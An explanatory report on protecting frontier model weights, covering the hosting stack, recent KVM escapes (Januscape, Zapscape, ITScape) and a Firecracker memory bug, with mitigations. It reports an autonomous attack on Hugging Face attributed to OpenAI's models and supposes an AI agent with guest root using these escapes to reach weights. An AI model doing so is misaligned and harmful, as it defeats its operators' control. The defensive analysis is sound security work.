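# Security of the infrastructure that hosts and isolates frontier model weights

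## What model weights are and what stands between them and an attacker

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training. A large language model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them, and a computer uses them in a long series of calculations to turn a user's question into an answer. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on machines they own or rent and send out only the answers. Weight security is the effort to stop anyone else from copying the weights. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

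Weights are expensive to make but cheap to use. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay none of that, but would need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, and might be able to work that out from the weights themselves. The dollar figures are old, but the gap between the training and running costs is so large that the exact amounts hardly matter.

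Theft is also permanent, because a developer cannot disable a copied file. The copy runs without any contact with the developer, and its holder can make more copies. Some safeguards, such as filters on requests and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's own servers and do not apply to a copy elsewhere. Others come from training, and whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, said of the safeguards on models whose developers deliberately publish the weights: "They can be bypassed. They're effectively meaningless." The same would hold for a stolen model. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, and refers to press reports about a Meta model in 2023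 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### The size of the files

The size of the files depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits each one takes up. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a model with one trillion weights fills 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits it fills 1 TB, and at 4 bits it fills 0.5 TB. Developers often serve models at lower precision (fewer bits per weight) because the model then takes up less memory and needs fewer chips.

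Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, is somewhat larger than this arithmetic implies. It has 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, so the files should take 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The excess probably comes from scaling factors, which such formats store alongside the weights, and from parts of the model that the developers left at higher precision.

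No single chip can hold that much. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run these models have their own fast memory, and Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of it. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, estimated before the release that Kimi K3 would need at least 1,680 GB. One configuration in their recipe, *Kimi-K3* (2026), spreads the model over two machines with eight H200s each. A user who ran the model on the same hardware with different software reported in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that each GPU held 102.75 GB of weights. An attacker who could read the memory of one of those GPUs would get about a sixteenth of the model, compared with all of it from storage.

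The size of the weights gives the defender some help. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth, and that a file that large is harder to smuggle out unnoticed. It is unclear how much harder. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it far more than developers do, though their main experiments used models of only 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

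### The path of one copy through a machine

The operator first stores the copy encrypted on a disk or storage server, where reading it requires both the file and the key. RAND defines five security levels and, from the second level up, asks developers to keep all keys in a dedicated key-management system. Weights are often stored in the Safetensors format. According to the PyTorch project, whose framework vLLM and similar programs build on, a Safetensors file contains a header and the raw numbers, but no executable code.

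Encryption stops protecting the weights when the machine loads the model, because GPUs calculate with unencrypted numbers. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the software reads the weights piece by piece from disk into host memory (the machine's main memory) and then copies each piece to the GPU. vLLM does much the same by default, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026).

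Cloud operators sometimes load a model's weights into host memory in advance so that the model starts faster. In *HydraServe* (2025), a separate process on each GPU server fetches the weights from remote storage into shared memory. In *DeepServe* (2025), management software predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads them into the page cache, where the operating system keeps the contents of files it has read. The weights may therefore be in host memory unencrypted before the serving program is ready to use them.

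The serving program, the process that loaded the weights, anyone with administrator rights on the machine, and the operating system could all read them there. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of AI models on phones, argues that encrypting a stored model does not stop a person with privileged access to the device, who can capture the model while it loads. The argument applies equally to servers. *Breaking the Ice* also covers two loaders that send the weights straight to GPU memory. Engineers built them for speed, but they also remove one place where an unencrypted copy would be held.

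The weights travel from host memory to the GPU over a connection called PCIe. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that this transfer is unencrypted by default. An instrument on the connection could record the weights. They then stay in GPU memory, unencrypted and unchanged, for as long as the service runs, because the GPU reads them again for every piece of text it produces. The GPU's driver, the part of the operating system that controls the chip, can access this memory, so anyone who controls the driver can too. Some GPUs can take part in an enclave, an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even then, according to Jain and colleagues, the hardware restricts access to GPU memory but does not encrypt its contents.

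The same researchers pieced together up to 11 GB of a model from a raw copy of that GPU memory in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had at least one correct answer to check the result against. Kimi K3 is more than 100 times larger, and they did not test a model of that size.

The path ends at the serving program, which takes in requests, runs the model on the GPUs and sends back the answers. RAND considers weights easier to secure than an architecture partly because most uses of a model require only these answers, not free access to the weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying.

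### The layers and the trusted computing base

The serving program runs on top of a stack of other software and hardware. From top to bottom, a full stack looks like this:

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Takes requests, runs the model on the GPUs, returns answers | vLLM |
| Container | Keeps a group of processes apart from others that share the same kernel | Docker containers |
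| Virtual machine monitor (VMM) | Sets up a virtual machine and imitates its devices, such as a disk or network card | QEMU, Firecracker |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual machines | KVM |
| Host kernel | Forms the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices for every program | Linux |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and runs inside its devices | Code stored on the mainboard or GPU |
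| Hardware | Executes everything above and enforces the lowest-level limits | Processor, GPU, and the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that a device may reach |

Containers and virtual machines both keep customers apart. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can let code break out of any of them. A virtual machine, or guest, runs its own kernel and interacts with the physical machine, or host, mainly through the hypervisor and the VMM. An escape occurs when code breaks out of a container or guest and gains access to the host. On Linux, the KVM hypervisor is part of the host kernel, although the table lists the two separately, and an attacker who takes control of KVM can take control of the host.

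Some installations lack one or more of these layers. For example, a developer may rent whole machines and run no guest virtual machines. An operator can also weaken a layer. The sample command in vLLM's recipe for Kimi K3 starts the container with `--privileged`, which lifts most of the restrictions that isolate the container from its host. Kimi K3 is a public model, so the command doesn't show how laboratories protect private ones, but an operator who reused it for a private model would lift the same restrictions.

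The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. If a cloud company promises that no customer can read another customer's memory, the TCB of that promise includes the layers from the VMM downwards, because an error in any of them may break it. A customer's serving program is outside the TCB, because an error in it exposes only that customer. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, describe using enclaves to take the host's operating system out of the TCB, where traditional designs often include it.

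### Memory safety

Much of this stack is C and C++ code, and these languages leave memory management largely to the programmer. A program is memory-safe if it can access only the memory it is entitled to, and only while it is entitled to it.

An out-of-bounds write breaks the first half of that rule. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes for a user's name and then copy in an 80-byte name without checking its length. The last 16 bytes overwrite whatever is next to the name in memory. If that is the record of the user's rights, the user has changed it.

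A use-after-free is a bug in which a program uses memory after giving it back. For example, a program might close a connection and give back the memory that held the connection's details, but keep the old address. The system then gives that memory to another task. When the program later follows the old address, it reads or changes the other task's data. An attacker who can choose what is stored there may be able to control what the program does.

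Memory-safe languages are designed to prevent both errors. In Rust, the one used most often in new kernel and hypervisor code, a check at the moment of access stops the program if the data would not fit, and the compiler rejects code that could use memory after giving it back. Stopping the program can still take a service down, but the attacker has not overwritten anything. The one large exception is code marked `unsafe`, which low-level programs sometimes need to handle memory or hardware directly. In that code, the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety.

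A logic error doesn't break any rules about memory access. Suppose a server checks that a user has logged in, but its programmer forgot to check that the requested file belongs to that user. Any logged-in user could then read the file, even though every memory access is valid. No language prevents this, because the compiler has no information about who should see which file.

### Four positions of attack

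How much each layer matters depends on where the attacker starts. A remote user of the service can only send requests, so they must find a flaw in the serving program or in the software in front of it. If the flaw lets them run code inside the serving program, the container and the virtual machine do little to protect the weights, because both enclose the weights along with the program and the attacker can read the weights without escaping either one. Limits on what the machine may send out are then the main obstacle.

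Hostile code in a neighbouring guest or container has to get through the kernel or the hypervisor to reach the weights. The code may belong to another customer of the same cloud, or to an attacker who broke into that customer's software. Jain and colleagues also count as a neighbour a GPU that another customer uses on the same high-speed connection. They note that large models typically occupy whole machines, which makes a direct neighbour less likely for frontier weights. However, machines on the same internal network can still reach each other.

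Administrators of the host don't need to exploit a flaw, because they already control the kernel and the hypervisor, which enforce the separation. An outsider who steals an administrator's password has the same control. Linux was not designed to resist administrators. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes ordinary programs as the primary source of attack, except those with enough privilege to perform trusted actions.

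Someone with physical access can bypass the software and attach instruments to the machine. That person may also be its operator, but physical attacks require different defences. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), the threat model of confidential virtual machines, which are whole guests inside an enclave, excludes physical attacks. The hardware can sign a statement about the code it is running (attestation), but this does not identify the company that hosts the machine, so customers still have to trust whoever owns the building.

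Many thefts would not require a flaw in any of these layers. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, so better code can block only some of them. Hostile code can also come from an AI model. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs programs to complete a task, can therefore act as a hostile neighbour. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the study of attacks by AI systems on their own hosting infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities in the field.

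### Three questions about a flaw

The flaws that researchers have found in these layers differ widely, and three questions make them comparable.

Memory errors, logic errors, careless settings and chip weaknesses need different fixes, and the damage alone often doesn't show which kind of flaw caused it.

Whether a memory-safe language would have prevented the mistake depends on the specific lines of code that contained it. A Rust program can contain a memory error in `unsafe` code, and a C program can fail because of a logic error that Rust would also have accepted.

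Once a mistake has given an attacker control of some layer, hardware isolation may still keep the weights out of reach. Whether it does can depend on what access the attacker has. An enclave might protect the weights from someone who has taken over the host kernel but not from someone who has opened the machine.

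## Flaws in the Linux hypervisor: Januscape and two related KVM escapes

Because KVM is part of the host kernel, an escape through it can expose every other guest on the machine. Researchers have published few such escapes. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, believed he had written the first public account of a KVM escape that did not rely on a bug in a separate program such as QEMU. He found the flaw he used about five months after it became exploitable, so few real systems ran the affected kernels. Between June and August 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three more escapes: ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape. The flaw behind Januscape had been in the kernel for about 16 years.

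### How KVM gives a guest its memory

An operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and keeps page tables for each program. Whenever the program reads or writes memory, the processor uses these tables to translate the program's addresses into addresses in the machine's memory. A guest's operating system does the same for its own programs, but its tables give addresses in the guest's memory, so a second translation has to turn those into host addresses.

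Current processors can do both translations in hardware, a feature Intel calls EPT and AMD calls NPT. The guest manages one set of tables, KVM manages the other, and the processor uses both. Older processors could do only one translation, so KVM had to merge the two sets into a single shadow page table and update it whenever the guest changed its own tables.

Hardware translation made shadow tables unnecessary for ordinary guests, but KVM still needs them for nested virtualization, which cloud customers use to run virtual machines inside the one they rent. Nested virtualization requires three translations, but the hardware can do only two. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that KVM falls back on shadow tables whenever it needs more translations than the hardware supports. A guest with nested virtualization can therefore reach old code that most guests never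 use, even on a new processor.

Each shadow page in these tables has 512 entries. KVM labels the page with a frame number, which identifies the part of the guest's memory the page represents, and a role, which determines how KVM interprets the page. If the role's `direct` flag is set, the page covers one continuous stretch of memory, so KVM can calculate where any entry leads by adding the entry's position to the frame number. Otherwise, the entries can lead anywhere, so KVM stores a list of their destinations.

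KVM also keeps a reverse map, which lists the entries that point to each frame of guest memory. When the host moves a page of memory to disk, for example, KVM uses the reverse map to find and cancel every entry that still points to the page's old frame.

### The bookkeeping error in Januscape

Januscape is CVE-2026-53359. Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* reproduces the kernel developers' description, which begins with a guest that maps a 2-megabyte block with a single table entry. KVM creates a shadow page for the block, with one entry for each of its 512 small pages, and sets the `direct` flag because those pages are consecutive.

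The guest's entry then changes to point to a lower-level table, whose own entries can point anywhere. KVM now needs a shadow page with the flag clear. But when KVM looked for an existing page to reuse, it compared only the frame numbers. If those matched, it reused the old page with the flag still set.

After that, KVM could add an entry to the reverse map under one frame number and look for it under a different one when removing it. Suppose the block began at frame 1,024, and entry 5 of the new table led to frame 7,300. KVM added the entry to the reverse map under 7,300. When it later discarded the shadow page, the `direct` flag caused it to calculate 1,024 + 5 = 1,029 and look there for the entry to remove. It therefore left the record under 7,300 in place and freed the page's memory. The next operation that went through the list for frame 7,300 followed a pointer into the freed memory,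 which is a use-after-free.

The fix is one line long. KVM now reuses a shadow page only if both the frame number and the role match.

This was the second repair to the same logic. In May 2026, the developers had fixed CVE-2026-46113, in which the frame number was wrong. The 2-megabyte mapping moved to a different part of memory, but KVM kept using the shadow page it had made for the old location. The May fix added a check of the frame number but did not cover the case in which the frame numbers match and the roles differ.

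Both flaws go back to an assumption in the first version of KVM that any shadow page it found in place was the right one. According to the kernel developers' account in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46113 kernel* (2026), this was "only an imprecision" until a change in 2010. Before then, KVM stored the frame number of every entry. After the change, it calculated the frame numbers for direct pages instead of storing them. This saved memory, but it meant that a wrongly reused page led KVM to search in the wrong place.

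Another error in the reverse map had come to light in March 2026. Roy (2026), in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, credits two Amazon employees with finding it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. KVM could overwrite an entry without first removing its record from the reverse map. The developer who introduced the error had reasoned that this "should be impossible", but a guest can have a virtual device write to its page tables, and those writes bypass the protection that normally alerts KVM to a change.

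### What Kim showed and what he reports

Kim's public demonstration crashes the host from inside a guest, which also stops every other guest on the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this takes seconds to minutes, and that a crash is the usual result because the kernel generally detects its damaged records and shuts down.

The more serious outcome requires the kernel to give the freed page to another task before KVM's clean-up reaches it. The clean-up then writes into that task's memory. An attacker can control where the clean-up writes but not what it writes. Kim says he has a second, unpublished program that uses this to run code on the host as root, the account with full administrator rights. In July, Xakep's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) reported that he did not yet plan to release it.

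Some outside evidence supports his claim. Kim wrote in *Januscape* (2026) that he had used the flaw successfully in kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on KVM. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), participants book time on a guest that is the only one on its physical machine, and try to attack the host through a flaw that is not yet public. If they succeed, they obtain a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Google pays $20,000 for crashing the host and $250,000 for a full escape. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports the higher sum, which suggests that Google accepted that Kim had gained control of the host.

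The payment doesn't show how reliably the attack would work on a busy cloud server with many guests. Published severity scores differ on how hard it is. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists the company's own score of 7.8 out of 10, with high attack complexity, and the cve.org record's score of 8.8, with low complexity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks in the wild when it was published.

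### ITScape and Zapscape

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) affects KVM on arm64 processors and does not involve shadow tables. Kim's *ITScape* describes the flaw as a race condition in the virtual interrupt controller, the part of KVM that imitates the hardware through which devices signal a processor. This means the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The affected code dates from April 2024 and the fix from June 2026. Kim demonstrated the escape on an emulated host, using one of the kernel's own test programs, and did not present it as ready for use against a real cloud.

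Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) is in the same shadow-table code as Januscape but has a different cause. Before KVM adds to a shadow table, it checks that the table's top page, or root, is still valid. It may also have to free older shadow pages to make room. KVM did the check first, but freeing the pages could then invalidate the root. When that happened, KVM built new pages under the invalid root, and those pages inherited the invalid mark. According to the kernel's description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026), the fix moves the check to after the pages have been freed.

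According to Kim's *Zapscape*, the code was vulnerable from July 2020 to July 2026. Exploiting the flaw requires kernel privileges in the guest and, on Intel processors, a host that offers the guest both four-level and five-level page tables. Unlike with Januscape, Kim published the complete escape, which ends with the guest creating a file on the host as root. However, his target was an AMD machine that QEMU emulated in software. An attacker would have to adapt the program to a real host's kernel. Kim calls this "not a difficult task" but has not published a demonstration of it.

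His emulated host ran Linux 7.1.3, one of the releases that fixed Januscape on July 4, so an operator who installed that update immediately was still vulnerable to Zapscape.

### Would Rust have prevented Januscape?

The case for Rust is that Januscape ended in a use-after-free, which safe Rust forbids. The reverse map could not have held a bare pointer to a shadow page that KVM might free, so the programmer would have needed another design. If the map had shared ownership of the page, for example, the forgotten record would have kept the page in memory. That would have wasted memory, which could still become a problem if a guest caused it often enough, but it would not have allowed a write into another task's data.

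Rust's types might also have caught the error earlier. A programmer could define direct and non-direct shadow pages as different types, and the compiler would then reject code that used one in place of the other. But the programmer would first have to see that the distinction matters. One who stored the role as an ordinary field, as the C code does, could still forget to compare it.

The case against is that page tables fit poorly with safe Rust. The kernel documentation describes the entries of a shadow page as "Accessed by both kvm and hardware". These entries contain numerical addresses that the processor follows without the compiler's involvement. Rust can't verify that the processor has finished with a table before the program frees it, so at least some of this code would have to be `unsafe`. The reverse map points to individual entries in those tables, so a Rust version written for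 speed might use raw pointers for it too, which would allow the same use-after-free.

Memory safety in the hypervisor's code also doesn't guarantee that guests stay isolated from each other. If KVM writes a valid number for the wrong page into a page table, the processor will let the guest use that page. The hypervisor has made no invalid memory access, so a compiler would not reject the code.

Rust would probably not have prevented the original mistake, because comparing one label instead of two is a logic error. It could have prevented the host takeover if the reverse map had been written in safe Rust, though that code would have used more memory or run more slowly. The same distinction applies to Zapscape, where KVM made a correct check at the wrong time. Safe Rust might have prevented the resulting use-after-free, but no compiler could have detected that freeing pages can make the check's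 result out of date.

### What follows for a host that holds weights

An attacker could use Januscape against a host that ran KVM on Intel or AMD processors, offered nested virtualization, and had a guest in which the attacker had root. The last condition is easy to meet on a public cloud, where customers normally have root on the machines they rent. An attacker who breaks into someone else's guest without root would first need another flaw to gain it, such as Dirty Frag, a set of Linux bugs that Kim disclosed in May 2026.

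An attacker with root on the host can, like an administrator, read weights from host memory or from any ordinary guest. A confidential virtual machine is designed to keep its memory secret even from such an attacker, but it cannot stop them from crashing the host.

Frontier models usually occupy whole physical machines, so a developer's own virtual machine is a more plausible threat than another customer's. A company might run an AI agent as root in a virtual machine so that the agent can install and test software. If that virtual machine offered nested virtualization and shared a host with a program serving the model, the agent would meet both conditions for the attack.

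A host that runs no guests can also be vulnerable. On some Linux distributions, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux, any user can open `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM. Kim says an ordinary user on such a host could use Januscape to become root. An attacker who had broken into a minor program, such as a monitoring tool, could then reach weights that the program had no permission to read. Operators can reduce this risk by allowing only accounts that need the file to open it.

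Updating the host's kernel removes the flaw, but fixes take time to reach hosts. The Januscape fix entered the main kernel source on June 19, 2026, where anyone could read it, and reached the stable releases 15 days later. Distributions then had to prepare their own packages. As of July 6, Debian had fixed its current stable release but not the two older ones, and most of SUSE's updates were still in testing. The fix for the companion flaw was also delayed for older kernels. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, said on May 5 that preparing it for them would take a while, and Bonzini (2026) announced on June 20 that versions for two of them were available. Cloud customers can't apply these fixes themselves because, as Ubuntu points out, the fix must go into the hypervisor's kernel.

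Switching off nested virtualization is quicker. The operator changes one setting for Intel or AMD and reloads KVM. On a host that uses hardware translation, this stops guests from reaching the shadow-table code. It would have blocked attacks from guests through Januscape, its companion flaw, the March flaw and Zapscape, even in the years before anyone found them. It would not have stopped ITScape, which is in a different part of KVM.

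A guest that only serves a model doesn't need to run further guests, so its operator loses nothing by disabling nested virtualization. Operators still need to check the setting, because defaults differ. Red Hat says the feature is off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, while the security company SecureLayer7 says most builds of KVM have it on. Operators who need nested virtualization for other work can run that work on machines that hold no weights.

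More flaws this old are likely to turn up. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says Januscape went unnoticed for so long because optional code gets minimal review. He expects AI tools to find more bugs that are 10 to 15 years old within 12 to 18 months. The code had some scrutiny, through Amazon's fuzzing and Google's rewards, but those efforts make his forecast more plausible. Operators of hosts that hold weights therefore have a reason to switch off optional features before anyone reports a flaw in them.

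## A virtual machine monitor written in Rust: Firecracker and its 2026 memory bug

Hostile code in a guest can attack the VMM as well as KVM, since the VMM processes every request the guest makes to its emulated disk and network card. QEMU, the usual VMM on Linux, is written in C. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in 2018, is a VMM with a narrower scope, written in Rust. In April 2026, AWS disclosed that Firecracker had an out-of-bounds write, a type of error that Rust is supposed to prevent.

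### Why Amazon replaced QEMU

AWS built Firecracker for services such as Lambda, which runs short programs, called functions, for customers who don't want to manage a server. At first, AWS ran each customer's functions in containers, inside virtual machines that no other customer shared. Giving every function its own virtual machine would isolate them better, but Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, calculate that a server with 1 TB of memory might have to hold up to 8,000 functions, because some use only 128 MB. Ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start and need too much memory to run in such numbers. Firecracker's small virtual machines, called microVMs, start in less than 125 milliseconds and each add less than 5 MB of memory overhead.

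Firecracker still relies on KVM and replaces only QEMU. For security, its designers wanted a memory-safe language and a smaller trusted computing base. In 2020, QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker had about 50,000. Much of the reduction came from omitting features. The team started from crosvm, Google's VMM for ChromeOS, and removed support for USB and GPUs, among other features.

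QEMU could imitate more than 40 devices. Firecracker offered only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of code. The team gave guests a disk that only reads and writes numbered blocks, rather than direct access to the host's file system, because file systems are large and complex and a guest could attack their code. Firecracker also left out PCI, the standard most computers use to find and configure devices. It used MMIO, a simpler method in which the guest controls a device by reading and writing certain memory addresses.

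The Rust code is only part of what a guest can attack. KVM added another 120,000 lines in the Linux kernel, and Firecracker also depends on the kernel to allocate memory and processor time. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted computing base. A flaw like Januscape would be just as serious under Firecracker as under QEMU.

### The jailer

Firecracker's designers didn't assume that Rust would stop every attack, so they included a second program, the jailer, to guard against what Agache and colleagues called "a hypothetical bug that allows the guest to inject code into the VMM". The jailer starts Firecracker and takes away most of its rights before the guest boots.

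A jailed Firecracker process can access only a directory that contains little more than its own program file and the resources of its one microVM, such as the disk image. It cannot see the host's other processes or network connections, and it has no administrator privileges. A filter in the kernel also limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, the process can make. The filter allows 24 system calls and checks their arguments, whereas QEMU can need up to 270. It also allows 30 device commands, 22 of which KVM requires.

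An attacker who took over a jailed process would be running code on the host, but could not open a file of weights elsewhere on the disk or read another program's memory. To do either, they would need a second flaw, probably in the kernel, which has to process the permitted system calls. A later escape from Firecracker went through the host kernel. The protection also depends on the operator, who can start Firecracker without the jailer.

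Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, so a guest that crashes its VMM shuts down only itself.

### Why a VMM needs unsafe code

In Rust code marked `unsafe`, the programmer can do a few extra things that the compiler cannot check, such as calling functions written in C or following a raw pointer (a memory address with no guarantee that anything valid is there). Rust's other rules still apply in this code.

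A VMM cannot avoid such operations. It reserves a large block of its own memory to serve as the guest's memory, and the guest can change the contents at any time without the compiler's involvement. To send a network packet, the guest writes the packet's location into that block. The VMM has to turn the location into an address and read from it, and the compiler cannot check in advance whether the location will be valid. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that any code that interacts with hardware must eventually use raw pointers, and notes that Java and Python have similar ways around their own protections.

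Programmers usually deal with this by wrapping the unsafe operation in a function that checks its inputs. For example, the function could compare a location and length with the size of the guest's memory, and follow the pointer only if the data fits. The rest of the program can then call this function without using `unsafe` itself. The wrapper works only if everything it checked is still true when it follows the pointer.

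### The bug in the PCI transport

Firecracker's disk and network card use virtio, a standard for virtual devices. The guest and the VMM exchange requests through a queue in the guest's memory. The guest sets the queue's location and size before activating the device. These settings should not change afterward, but Firecracker's PCI version of virtio let the guest change them. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes the result as an out-of-bounds write. Anthropic (2026), which reported the bug, lists it as enabling out-of-bounds access on the host.

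Neither description includes the faulty code, but the error probably works like this. Suppose the guest requests a queue of 256 entries, and the VMM checks that they fit in the guest's memory. After activation, the guest changes the size to 1,024. If the VMM uses the new size without repeating the check, it can write past the end of the guest's memory and into the VMM's own memory.

The CVE record also lists a division by zero. A guest might cause this by setting the queue size to zero, because programs often divide by the size of a circular queue to find the next position. Rust stops the program when that happens, so the guest would stop only its own virtual machine.

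The flaw affects versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. An attacker needs root in the guest, which is enough to crash the VMM. According to AWS, running code on the host also requires other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot configurations (a snapshot is a saved copy of a running virtual machine). The operator selects the kernel when setting up a microVM, so a service that lets customers supply their own is probably more exposed than one that uses a standard kernel.

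The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces the full record. AWS scored the flaw at 8.7 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the standard severity scale and 7.5 on version 3.1, and rated attack complexity as high on both. On April 8, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation. In an automated forecast from October, the chance of exploitation within 30 days was about 0.2%.

PCI is off by default in Firecracker, and the older MMIO method does not have the flaw. AWS says none of its services were affected. Operators who had turned PCI on could turn it off until they updated, though this might make disks and networking slower. That suggests people want PCI in Firecracker for its speed. The original team had decided Firecracker could do without PCI and left it out of the 2020 design, so the bug came with a feature added later.

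A company that holds weights would most likely use Firecracker to contain programs that an AI agent writes and runs. MicroVMs start quickly, and the operator can discard them after each task. An agent with root in a microVM that used PCI could have tried to exploit this bug. The weights themselves would probably not be in a microVM, because the 2020 design gives guests no access to a GPU. If they were in another program on the same host, the agent would still have to escape the jailer to reach them. A confidential virtual machine would add protection for the weights even if the agent then took over the host's kernel.

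### Anthropic's unnamed VMM

AWS published its bulletin on April 7, 2026, the same day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, report that it found a memory-corruption bug in a "production memory-safe VMM". They did not name the VMM because the bug had not yet been fixed.

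For searches of this kind, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked each report.

The VMM bug was in an unsafe operation and let a hostile guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. Carlini and colleagues consider it easy to use for a denial-of-service attack and possibly as part of a larger exploit. The model could not produce a working exploit.

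The same model did much better against other targets. It wrote working exploits 181 times for known bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, although the test left out the browser's sandbox. It also wrote an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gave root access over the network. Its failure against the VMM is therefore some evidence that the bug was hard to exploit. But the researchers don't explain what stopped it, so we can't assume it was Rust, and a better attacker might have succeeded.

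This bug is probably CVE-2026-5747, but no published source confirms it. Firecracker is a memory-safe VMM in production use, both accounts describe an out-of-bounds write by a guest, and the CVE record lists Anthropic as the finder. However, other VMMs are also written in Rust, including crosvm and Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which shares much of its code with Firecracker. Two details also count against the match. Carlini and colleagues describe the bug as unpatched on the day AWS announced a fix, though they may have written that passage earlier. They also describe the crash as an attack on the host, whereas a crash in Firecracker ends only one guest.

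The credit to Anthropic doesn't show which model found the bug, because Anthropic lists discoveries by several Claude models together. In April, the security company VulnCheck counted 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and found that only one was explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues provided a way to settle the question. They published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for their evidence of the VMM bug. They promised to release the file within 135 days of reporting the bug, so that anyone could check it against the hash. The version of their post edited on April 9 contains only the hash. Anthropic's list also has hashes, but they come from a different function and different documents, so comparing the two doesn't help.

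### Is memory safety an illusion?

A VMM written in Rust needs unsafe code to handle the guest's memory, so the compiler can't guarantee memory safety where a hostile guest has the most influence. A sceptic could argue that the bug shows Rust's protection to be an illusion in a VMM. Expert review doesn't guarantee safety either. The security company X41 (2023) audited rust-vmm, a set of components that Firecracker shares with other VMMs, and found it "highly robust and secure". But that audit covered the shared components, and AWS locates the 2026 bug in Firecracker's PCI transport.

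The opposite argument is that Rust confined the danger to a small part of the program. Safe Rust cannot write out of bounds, so an unsafe operation must have made the faulty write. An auditor can find every place where this could happen by searching the source code for `unsafe`. In a C program, any line that handles memory might be responsible, and QEMU had 28 times as many lines as Firecracker.

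The second argument is stronger, but an auditor has to read more than it implies. The original mistake was to let the guest change a setting at the wrong time, which is a logic error and may well have been in safe code. The unsafe operation could have been correct as long as the queue's size stayed the same, in which case someone who read only that operation would have found nothing wrong. The auditor also has to find all the safe code that could change that size. That is still realistic in a program as small as Firecracker. In 2020, its disk code, including the MMIO part, came to about 1,400 lines.

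Separate types, which might have helped against Januscape, could also have prevented this mistake. If a queue had one type during setup and another once active, and only the setup type allowed resizing, the compiler would reject code that resized an active queue. Alternatively, the VMM could check every access against the limits of the guest's memory, which would take more time but would turn a harmful write into a crash.

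Anthropic's list gives a rough idea of how often such bugs turn up in Rust. As of November 2, 2026, it had about 95 published CVEs. Around two thirds were memory errors, nearly all in programs written mainly in C or C++, such as FreeRDP and LibreOffice. One of the memory errors was in Firecracker, and another was a use-after-free in a Rust file of Suricata, a network security tool that mixes C and Rust. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose which programs to search. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory errors partly because so much critical software is written in C and C++.

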